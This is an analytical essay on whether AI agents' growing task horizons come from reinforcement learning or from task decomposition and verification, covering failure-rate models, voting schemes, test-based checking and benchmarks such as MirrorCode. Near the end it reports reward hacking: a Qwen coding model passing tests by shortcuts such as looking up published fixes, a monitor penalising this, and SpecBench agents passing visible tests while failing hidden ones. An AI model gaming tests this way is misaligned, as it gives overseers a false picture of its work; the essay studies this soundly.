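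No such program is available for a competition problem, where the solver has to find the steps. On AIME 2024, a difficult 30-question mathematics exam, gradual training raised the score from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of about a question and a half. Training on single problems gave a score of 6.9%. On a set of logic puzzles the score rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but in geometry it fell slightly. Some of what the model learned therefore seems to help with problems that nobody has divided in advance. *R-Horizon* (2025) also joins short problems into dependent chains for RL, and its tests suggest that this training leads models to allocate their reasoning better.

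Shortening also helps outside language models. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated robots that learned from recorded movements. The tasks were to rearrange eight cubes, solve two sizes of a light-switching puzzle, and walk a humanoid through a giant maze. Even with up to a billion recorded steps for each environment, 1,000 times the usual amount, none of the four standard methods could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't fix the problem.

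The researchers then shortened the horizon with a method called SHARSA, which first picks a subgoal and then the movements that lead to it. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though none mastered them all. On some tasks, choosing subgoals first also significantly improved a method that uses no RL and only imitates the recorded movements.

The robots struggle partly for a different reason than language models do. Several standard methods estimate the value of a situation from their own estimate for the next one, so errors build up. In a test where the agent had to remember between 256 and 4,096 correct choices in a row, a version that estimated across 64 steps at a time held up better than one that went a single step at a time. Motwani and colleagues reward the final answer directly and don't chain estimates in this way. Shortening helps in each of the studies,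 but they don't identify one common reason.

### Shorter versions of a task and pieces of a task

In all three studies, a newcomer could take over halfway through with almost no briefing. A half-finished Sudoku contains everything the next player needs, continuing a chain of word problems requires only the latest answer, and the robots receive a description of their current state at every step. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether RL would help as much on a task where a newcomer needs days to catch up. The closest evidence is a test of reasoning over very long documents, on which Motwani and colleagues' model improved from 35.0% to 37.9%.

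Shortening a task doesn't require dividing it. A developer could train a model to find faults in tiny programs, then in larger ones, without splitting any fault hunt between workers. Gradual training needs easier examples of the same kind of task, which may exist even if the final task has no separable parts. A decomposable task has the advantage that its parts can serve as exercises. Each function in the translation job is already a short task with a test, whereas somebody has to invent the small fault hunts and make sure they resemble the large ones.

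A model trained only on short tasks can also master them and still fail on longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model learned four-step tasks perfectly but solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and none with sixteen steps. The model learned from worked examples instead of RL, so the result doesn't directly contradict the Sudoku study.

The best length seems to depend on the task and on how much the model has already learned. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a fixed limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld, where agents work across several apps, but hurt and destabilised training on BFCL, a second benchmark. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents with a smaller budget at first and expands it to 75 turns once the model can use the extra turns. A run with 75 turns from the start did no better early on than one limited to 25, and then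 got worse. Too low a limit can also hurt. When *LexiHorizon* (2026) halved the amount of text a search agent could work with, from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the share of valid answers fell from 99.88% to 66.97%.

### How long training rollouts are

AI companies publish little about how long their RL rollouts last. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said of RL in an 80,000 Hours interview published in June 2026 that "we're running it over a week at most". It isn't clear whether "we" meant his company or the whole field. In July, OpenAI wrote that the actions of long-running models may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. That statement is about how long models may run, which can be longer than they ever ran in training, so it doesn't establish whether any rollouts now last more than a week.

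A week is also far longer than the five to ten minutes of an ordinary Composer 2 session. Shah's figure is an upper limit, so most rollouts may be much shorter.

Neither figure measures human working time. A week of non-stop running is 168 hours. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it does 840 hours of human work in a week, or about five months at 40 hours a week. An agent that spends most of the week waiting for experiments to finish does far less. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists several other measures of length, including tool calls, tokens and changes to the outside world. Its main example took 98 actions and 22 minutes but made only two outside changes: a new account name and a message that went to the wrong person.

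An agent that finishes a project that would take a human a month may not have gone beyond its training. At five times human speed, a month of work (167 hours) takes about 33 hours. If the agent has practised on rollouts of that length, RL could have taught it the necessary skills directly, and the project requires no surprising ability to generalise.

The conclusion is different if rollouts typically last ten minutes. At the same speed, ten minutes covers 50 minutes of human work, and a 1,000-hour project is 1,200 times as long. The small models in these studies didn't generalise to tasks nearly that much longer than the ones they trained on. The Sudoku models went from training puzzles with at most 30 empty cells to puzzles with 45, and the word-problem model solved 2.2% of eight-problem chains after training on chains of up to five. Larger models may generalise much better, but it would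 be remarkable if they could handle tasks 1,200 times as long in a single uninterrupted effort.

Success on a long task would be much less remarkable if the agent restarted from notes every ten minutes, because each session would then be no longer than a training rollout. To judge how far a model has generalised, we therefore need to know how long it worked between restarts and how much information it had to carry from one session to the next.

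### Training a model to divide its own work

Developers can also use RL to teach a model to divide up a task. Cursor trained Composer 2 to summarise its own context, so the model practises writing the notes it will later continue from. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had trained with RL as an orchestrator that hands parts of a job to other agents working in parallel. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with a planner that writes subgoals and an executor that carries them out. *KLong* (2026) describes two other methods: Context-Folding, which gives an agent active control over its working context, and MEM1, which uses RL to train agents to work through long tasks with a constant amount of memory.

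Delegation may also make credit assignment easier. Suppose an orchestrator gives out 20 assignments, and each one takes a helper 50 turns. The helpers take 1,000 turns in total, but the orchestrator makes only 20 decisions. This makes its task short enough to learn from, much as bundling moves shortened the Sudoku puzzles for Kim and colleagues. The reward is still noisy, because a helper's mistake can make a sensible assignment fail.

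For a model like this, the training and decomposition explanations are compatible. Suppose it completes the online shop by giving the payment code and the stock code to separate helpers. Without RL, it might have divided the work badly or not at all, and if the shop had no separable parts, learning to divide work would have helped little. The part of the gain that appears only when both conditions hold is the *interaction* between training and decomposability, and crediting all of it to either one would be a mistake.

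Training can even change how decomposable a project is for an AI, because better notes reduce the time lost at each handoff. In a relay of 30-minute stints, an agent that spends 15 minutes of each stint catching up takes 2,000 hours to finish a 1,000-hour project. If RL taught it to write notes that it could read in five minutes, the total would fall to 1,200 hours. The same training might do little for the fault hunt, where it is hard to tell in advance which clues to write down.

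## How errors, checks and recovery determine task length

Even if workers in a relay pass each other excellent notes, the task will fail if one of them makes a mistake and nobody notices. How long a task an agent can finish depends on how often it makes mistakes, how many are caught, and whether it can recover from the rest. Both RL and splitting a task into pieces can improve all three, and the success curve may look the same either way.

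### A constant failure rate

The simplest model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in minutes of skilled human work. Suppose an agent gets through four hours of work half the time. It then gets through the next four hours half the time too, so it completes 25% of eight-hour tasks. With *t* for the length of the task and *T* for the 50% horizon:

probability of success = 2^(−t/T)

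At an 80% success probability, t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, where T is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 T. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of T.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model for AI agents in 2025 and abandoned it the next year in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The model would fit a task made up of many equally risky steps, where an error at any step ended the attempt.

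In this model, splitting a task into pieces does not by itself make success more likely. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would have an 89% chance of completing each ten-minute piece, so its chance of completing all six would still be 50%. Splitting helps only if it changes something else, for instance by allowing a check after each piece or by giving the agent less to keep track of.

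The assumption of a constant failure rate fit the agents of early 2025 reasonably well. Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's leading model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close for such noisy data. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. Given its 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of almost 4 hours, but METR's numbers imply little more than 1 hour.

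### A failure rate that falls

Ord changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This is a standard curve for survival times, with an extra parameter, *k*, for how the failure rate changes as the task goes on:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. According to Ord, most were near 0.6, while the estimate for METR's human testers was about 0.37.

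The table compares three models for a hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon: a constant rate, a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6, and METR's S-shaped curve with a steepness of 1.

| Length of task | Constant rate | Weibull | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |

The choice of curve greatly affects estimates for very long tasks and for high success rates. On the 40-hour task, a person with the same four-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.37 would succeed about 20% of the time. The Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. He concludes that nobody knows what length of task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

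A failure rate that falls during a task could be a sign of recovery. An agent that hasn't failed in the first few hours may have understood the problem and learned which approaches don't work. If RL had taught models to do this, *k* should have dropped as models improved. Ord reports that *k* hardly changed, and that the progress came from a lower failure rate at every stage of a task. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% and 50% horizons also doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 and 207 days respectively, as they would if the curve kept its shape.

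Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human *k* than other models, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average. Its estimated *k* was similar to theirs, which puzzled him, though he suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

A falling failure rate can also arise without recovery. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are easy for an agent, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour. The failure rate is constant on every task. Overall, the agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks.

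If we read these averages as a single curve, the agent fails 27% of the time in the first hour but only about 4% in each hour between the eighth and the sixteenth. The rate falls without the agent becoming more careful, because it fails nearly all the long hard tasks and its successes at those lengths are almost all on easy ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced the whole curve, and so could a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. Opus 4.6's curve easily meets this condition. Such a curve can't show that agents recover, no matter how much data METR collects for it.

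Running the same task several times can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a four-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of an eight-hour task with the same difficulty per hour. This also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls during a task, the chance of two successes at four hours equals the success rate at some length above eight hours. If it rises, the matching length is below eight hours.

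Zhao applied this idea to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, comparing runs from different batches suggested a rising rate rather than a constant or falling one. The main analysis of the newer release gave the same result for nine of ten leading models, but the result held for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

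The method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, and METR's data isn't enough to confirm this. Without that assumption, the result may only mean that the difficulty of tasks for AI grows faster than the time people need to finish them. Zhao's analysis seems enough to reject Hamilton's curve as evidence of recovery, but it doesn't establish that agents get worse as they work.

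### The same success curve from two causes

Improvements are harder to interpret than single curves. If any uncorrected error causes a 100-step task to fail, a model that makes an error on 1% of steps and corrects none of them completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or 37%.

If further training cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the probability of completing all 100 steps becomes 0.999^100, or about 90%. A test after each step can raise the probability to about the same level without changing the model, if it catches 90% of errors and lets the model retry the step. On each attempt, the model is right 99% of the time, the test catches an error 0.9% of the time, and it misses one 0.1% of the time. The model has to repeat fewer than one step in a hundred.

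| Agent | 100 steps | 500 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tests | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| Better-trained model, no tests | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| Original model with tests | 90% | 60% | 687 steps |

In both cases the 50% horizon grows about tenfold, and the two success curves differ by at most about one percentage point. We therefore can't tell from passes and fails alone which change took place.

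Even knowing that an agent used tests isn't enough to determine whether its success came from the task or from RL. Tests that came with the project are a property of the task. If RL taught the model to write its own, that ability is a gain from training, but it helps only on tasks that allow such tests. Both kinds of tests are common in real software work.

The example also assumes that errors are independent, that the test never rejects correct work, and that the test runs before the next step builds on a mistake. If the only test comes at the end, the original model has to repeat the whole task until an attempt passes. That takes 2.7 attempts on average for 100 steps, which is practical, but about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

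### When the plan and the knowledge are given

In real tasks it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because it had a bad plan, lacked knowledge or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolated the third cause by giving each model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The plan came one word at a time, and on each turn the model had to add the given word's number to a running total.

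All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the main group, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have kept its chance above 50% until about turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge or harder reasoning.

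Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the session went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, and their size did not prevent this. This effect, called self-conditioning, makes the failure rate rise during a task.

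Qwen3's reasoning models, which are trained with RL to think before each answer, did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text. But these models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and their output suggested that they treated each turn as a new problem. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

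The researchers got a similar benefit with no training by hiding all but the most recent turns from models without reasoning, which improved accuracy significantly. So RL and a simple change to the scaffold can both reduce the same fault. Hiding the history works here because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. In the search for the bug that corrupts one order a day, it would remove the clues found in earlier turns.

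Checking was less successful. The researchers told models to verify their previous total before each new addition. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context windows sooner. The reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check. It is therefore generous to assume that a test catches 90% of errors when the model has to check its work using only its own reasoning.

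A second experiment gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, failed beyond a handful of words when it had to answer directly. R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, the most of any model in the 2025 comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. RL probably accounts for only part of the difference between V3 and R1, because merely letting models write out their steps also helped a great deal.

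Adding numbers is very different from building software. The researchers also looked at annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs count as mistakes is subjective. Their arithmetic task shows more clearly that a model can know how to do every step and still fail the whole task, and that training isn't the only remedy.

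### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the other remedy to its extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost completely as the number of disks grew.

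The researchers gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without RL-trained reasoning. Each copy received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position, which were then passed to the next copy.

Several copies of the model answered each step independently until one answer led every other by three votes. The system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of very long answers were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of short ones.

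At one error per thousand moves, a single pass through the puzzle would contain about a thousand errors. If errors are independent and any answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a wrong answer wins only about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. The actual run had none, although errors in individual votes weren't perfectly independent. The model repeatedly had trouble with a few positions, one of which took 18 rounds of voting.

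Short pieces are essential to this method because votes have to match. If each copy had to make 1,000 moves, most answers would contain a mistake and few would agree. With a 1% error rate per move, pieces of that length would cost more than 10,000 times as much as one-move pieces, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula. Voting added little in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where each model still had its whole history in its context. That history may have led the copies to make the same mistakes.

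The experiment is strong evidence that an unchanged model can go from dozens of steps to a million if somebody divides the task well. But the researchers divided this task themselves. They decided what counted as a step, wrote the strategy into every prompt and chose a puzzle in which the position of the disks is all a newcomer needs to know, so handoffs added almost no work. The models didn't depend entirely on this help, since they usually suggested the same strategy when asked for one. Still, the strategy for this puzzle is widely known, whereas a new software project needs its own design.

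Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight from execution and claim to have tested only execution. They also tried having agents divide the task themselves and vote on the proposed divisions, with promising early results on multiplying long numbers. They leave open whether there are important problems that can't be divided this finely, or for which finding the division would take too much computing.

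Complete isolation also prevents later agents from repairing an error, so voting has to catch it immediately. An agent that sees only the current position can't be misled by old mistakes, but it also can't look back to find where things went wrong. *LEAD* (2026), whose full title refers to breaking a "no-recovery bottleneck", uses single-step isolation as a baseline on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle about jumping checkers.

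### Five reasons why long tasks may be harder

Agents fail at long tasks for reasons besides step errors. A researcher with experience at METR has suggested five possible reasons for failure, and training agents or splitting tasks would help with some more than others.

| Why longer tasks may be harder | Would training fix it? | Would splitting fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| They are less well defined and need more judgment | With difficulty, because good judgment is hard to reward | Not unless someone makes the important judgments first |
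| They need more specialised knowledge | Yes, if training covers the field | No, because some piece will still need that knowledge |
| They have more steps at which something can go wrong by chance | Yes, by making errors rarer | Only if something checks the pieces |
| They are longer than the model's training tasks, and its errors pile up in its context | Yes, through longer rollouts and practice at recovering | Yes, if each piece is short and starts with a clean context |
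| They require managing time and resources | Probably, if rollouts have realistic limits | Partly, because a plan can give each piece a budget |

The researcher doubts that a lack of knowledge explains METR's results, because models seem to know the relevant fields well. Chance errors are probably part of the explanation, but a simple version of that theory doesn't explain why horizons differ so much between kinds of work. The researcher also cites the falling failure rate as evidence against the simple version, but this evidence is weaker than it appears if METR's suite mixes easy and hard tasks.

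When an AI succeeds on a large project, the reason is hardest to identify if the obstacle was chance errors or a growing context. Training could have removed either obstacle, but so could a good scaffold if the project was divisible, as with the chained word problems.

We would learn more from tasks that require judgment and managing resources. Suppose an agent has eight hours to get the best result it can from a machine-learning experiment. One helper can prepare the data and another can run the tests, but someone still has to notice after three hours that the approach isn't working and decide whether the remaining five hours are enough to try another. If agents became much better at that decision after RL, without anyone planning the work for them, that would support the training explanation in a way the Towers of Hanoi example can't undermine.

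## Why tasks that are easy to check confuse the two explanations

The large projects in Greenblatt's post need much less judgment than a machine-learning experiment with a deadline, because a program can check most of the work. Suppose a company wants to replace an old spreadsheet program and has 2,000 tests that each compare the new program's output with the old one's. A developer can use tests like these to reward a model during RL. An agent can also run them while it works and fix whatever fails. The tests also divide the project into small jobs, each of which is finished when a failing test passes.

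If the agent finishes the spreadsheet program, any of these three advantages could be the reason. Ease of checking is a *confounder*, a factor linked to both suspected causes that makes it hard to tell which one produced the result.

### How tests divide a project

In the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the commenter who proposed limiting each worker's hours described how a newcomer could join such a project. The newcomer picks one failing test, looks at the original program to see what should happen, writes the missing code, and runs the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Someone with a few days could make steady progress this way.

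The commenter would expect a giant team of such people to make a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests don't cover, and to write code that is hard to maintain. AI rewrites of existing software seem to have roughly the same faults. This is some evidence for the decomposition explanation, but RL could also produce these faults, because a reward for passing tests doesn't penalize faults that the tests don't detect.

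In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a case in which a new check made a job divisible. He had 16 copies of Claude build a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. While many tests were failing, each copy worked on a different one. The copies got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling the kernel was a single giant task, so every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

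Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by giving more files to GCC. They could then fix different bugs in parallel, and eventually Claude's compiler could handle every file.

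Nobody retrained the model between the two attempts, so RL can't explain why the second one worked. But the agents didn't find the solution themselves, and few projects have a finished product like GCC to compare against. Carlini also warns that the check has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt is mainly concerned with software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't require ideas that aren't already on the internet. He argues that agents do so well on these tasks because they can write a set of tests and then spend huge amounts of time using it to improve their work. Agents can recover from most bad decisions because later tests usually expose the damage. Several agents can also write separate sets of tests so that one faulty set doesn't ruin the project.

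In March 2026 he estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. For tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, he put the horizon at a half to a third of METR's figure, and this gap didn't seem to be growing quickly. These are all one researcher's judgments, based on a handful of demonstrations that include some of his own projects and Carlini's compiler. Nobody had timed people on a representative set of such tasks.

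The table applies his factors to METR's central figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is itself very uncertain.

| Kind of task | Factor | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tasks at AI companies | 1/3 to 1/2 | 4 to 6 hours |
| METR's suite | 1 | 12 hours |
| Easy to verify, as he had expected | 4 | 48 hours |
| Easy to verify, his estimate | 20 | 240 hours, or six working weeks |
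| Easy to verify, a plausible higher value | 100 | 1,200 hours, or about seven months |

Greenblatt also directly estimated the horizon on easy-to-verify tasks at between a month and several years, if the agent is allowed to spend about as much as a person would cost. Three years would require a factor of about 500, so his estimate is very loose. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. A 50% horizon mostly reflects differences between tasks, so an agent may be unable to do many six-week tasks even when they are easy to verify.

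In the earlier 100-step example, the factor of 20 could come from tests that catch 95% of errors or from RL that cuts the error rate to a twentieth, so we can't tell the cause from the factor alone.

Greenblatt says he had overlooked that easy checking both lets companies optimise their models for such tasks and lets the models keep applying labour at run time. His results also raised his opinion of how well RL works, so he doesn't attribute everything to checking at run time.

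### Who can check the work

To compare the two benefits, Greenblatt ranks tasks by who can check them. Agents do best on tasks they can check themselves. They do worse on tasks that a developer can readily check for training or evaluation but the AI can't easily check on its own, and worst on tasks that are harder for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third.

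The table adds an example and an invented horizon for each kind of task, along with a fourth kind that his ranking leaves out.

| Who can check | Can developers train on it? | Can the AI check itself? | Example | Invented horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer and AI | Yes | Yes | Rewriting a program to match the original's output | 160 hours |
| Trainer only | Yes | No | Predicting the result of an experiment the developer has already run | 8 hours |
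| Neither | No | No | Choosing which research project to fund | 4 hours |
| AI only | No | Yes | Matching a program of a kind that was missing from training | Unknown |

If the kinds of task are otherwise alike, being able to train on a task doubles the horizon in this example, from 4 hours to 8. Letting the AI check its own work multiplies it by another 20. The ranking would then suggest that checking at run time contributes far more than training does.

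The three known horizons don't determine the missing one, which affects how much of the gain should be credited to checking alone. Suppose a model with no training on such tasks reached 80 hours once it could check its work. Checking would then multiply the horizon by 20 with or without the training. But if that model reached only 8 hours, checking alone would double the horizon, training alone would also double it, and the remaining factor of 10 would come from their interaction, because the model would need RL to learn how to write good tests and respond to failures.

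It's hard to find tasks for the last row, because developers can usually train on anything that a model can easily check. Writing code in a new programming language with a good set of tests might qualify until developers train on it.

### What could undermine the inference

Greenblatt's ranking is an impression, as he writes only that the gaps "seem" to differ in this way and doesn't list the tasks in each group or estimate a horizon for each.

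His numbers for METR's suite and internal company tasks could provide rough support. METR scores its tasks automatically, but an agent can't always run the scorer itself, so the suite partly resembles tasks that only a trainer can check. Many internal tasks are hard for anyone to check. On that reading, the larger drop is a factor of 20 and the smaller one a factor of 2 or 3.

However, the smaller factor may be misleading if the times for internal tasks are those of employees who know the code. The difference METR found between contractors' and maintainers' times is more than enough to reverse a twofold or threefold gap.

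Tasks that are easy to check may also be easy to divide. Greenblatt says that much of the software in his easy-to-verify class consists of many separate things that need to get done. He treats the need for clever ideas as a separate dimension, and mentions that software with difficult algorithms, or with many processes running at once, is much harder to build step by step. Such software can still have excellent tests. Greenblatt doesn't report whether agents do as well on it as on the spreadsheet program, but if they did, divisibility would matter less than the commenter thinks.

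Developers have probably also trained models much more on some kinds of task than on others. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an automated system that turns changes to public software into training tasks with tests. Few fields outside programming and mathematics have such an easy way to produce training tasks. Differences in the amount of RL could therefore explain part of the drop in success between tasks a model can check itself and tasks only the trainer can check.

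Flawed checks can also make a task look harder than it is. The Qwen team found that coding tasks one of its models never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions, or tests that didn't match the instructions, than tasks it often solved. When a task is difficult to check, some of a model's apparent failures may therefore be errors in the check.

### Adding a check to an unchanged model

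Keeping the model the same and changing only the check is a cleaner way to measure the value of checking at run time. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex with and without a verifier that examines the agent's claims while the agent works and returns objections and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved only with the verifier | Solved only without it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
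| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 87 | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| CyberGym (software security) | 50 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

On one of the mathematics problems, the agent first gave the same wrong answer in both conditions. The verifier refuted it, and the agent corrected it. The gains are fairly convincing overall, although a split as uneven as 16 to 6 or 11 to 3 would occur about one time in twenty even if the verifier made no difference. Some of the benefit may also come from the extra computing.

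Checking seems to help even without tests. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a model checks its own finished work with the same tools it used to produce it, without an answer key or a stronger judge. On long tasks, checking the work and revising it based on the results raised average scores over a single attempt by 6.2 points for a Flash model and 6.4 for an Opus model.

These experiments show that run-time checking has an effect of its own. They don't show that it could multiply a horizon by 20, because they measure success on fixed sets of tasks, not how success changes with task length. The models had also been through RL already, so the experiments can't show how much a model without RL would gain from the same checks.

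### Why better scaffolds may not explain the gap

METR's scaffolds may not make agents write enough tests, which would matter if success depends heavily on checking at run time. Greenblatt thinks better scaffolds might make a moderately large difference on METR's suite but wouldn't close most of the gap. He attributes the gap mainly to METR's tasks, which are harder to check and to improve step by step. Many of those still unsolved aren't typical software engineering, and he thinks agents lack abilities for them that no scaffold would supply.

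He expects scaffolds to matter when a task would fill at least about a third of the model's context window. In his own large projects, results depended surprisingly little on the prompt and scaffold settings.

His reply to the commenter in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* appears to conflict with this. He says that his scaffold mostly just divides tasks, and that current AIs effectively need something like it to do well. Both statements can be true. A scaffold that assigns failing tests may be essential for the spreadsheet program but add little to a search for faults that has no such tests. The difference between the two would then still come from the task. Running the same scaffold on both kinds of task, with a similar budget for the AI each time, would test this.

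### Taste and judgment

Greenblatt thinks AIs have quite bad "taste" and "judgment" in many fields, meaning they are bad at making decisions when the right choice isn't obvious. He thinks these skills are improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He finds that poor taste is often the main obstacle on software tasks with looser instructions, and that it lowers code quality even when the instructions are very precise.

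He suggests this may be because taste comes mostly from *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or from RL in the particular field. Taste also doesn't seem to carry over well between fields. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole, so fields without much RL would improve at roughly that slower rate.

If he is right, RL produces large gains, but mainly in the fields where developers apply it. That fits a narrow version of the training explanation and counts against the broad one, which predicts improvement on all long tasks. His account is still hard to distinguish from the decomposition explanation, because tasks that require taste, such as designing a program's overall structure, also tend to be hard to divide.

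### When the tests miss the point

All three advantages of an automatic check depend on its quality. *The Verification Horizon* argues that any check is only a stand-in for what people want, and that a good one must be practical to use at the scale of training, faithful to the goal and hard to cheat. Tests are easy to run at that scale and fairly hard to cheat, but they cover only a small part of the goal. AI judges can cover more, but a model in training may learn to fool them. Human experts are too expensive to use at scale.

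The Qwen team measured the damage by training a coding model and rewarding it for passing tests. Some attempts passed by taking shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. The team then trained with a monitor that examined each attempt and penalised these shortcuts. The table gives average results over three benchmarks.

| Result | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
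| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more tasks in total but solved far fewer properly. The improvement from training with the monitor may be somewhat overstated, because the same kind of monitor was used in both training and evaluation, and a model could have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't detect.

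Checking gets harder when an agent builds a whole project from a written description. For such projects, the Qwen team had AI evaluators choose the best of up to four versions, then judged their choices against the original project's tests. The strongest evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 70.4% of the time. That is much better than chance, but its choices would still be a noisy reward for RL.

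Agents that are not being trained can also satisfy a test without meeting its purpose. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written separate code for each type of command and the pieces didn't share the information that a combined query needs.

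The difference between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile, the value that nine out of ten runs fall below, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and Zhao and colleagues note that some larger tasks are modular and easier to divide.

They call the whole difference *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. "Bad division of labour" seems a better description of most cases, since deliberate cheating was rare. The visible tests divided the project into features, and the agents completed the features without connecting them properly.

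Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the difference from 35 points to 9 on the database task, showing that the agents could connect the parts once a test required it. For a compiler, the difference grew by 25 points, because its parts depend on each other so closely that the agents struggled to satisfy all the tests at once.

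## What the largest completed software projects show

Agents sometimes pass every visible test and still connect the parts of a program badly. They can catch this mistake more easily when copying an existing program, because they can run the original to see how two features should work together. The best evidence on such projects comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

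### Rebuilding a program from the outside

In a MirrorCode task, an agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation and some example tests, and run the original program on any input. An agent copying a calendar utility could run both programs for February of a leap year and compare the outputs character by character. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and cryptography and compression software.

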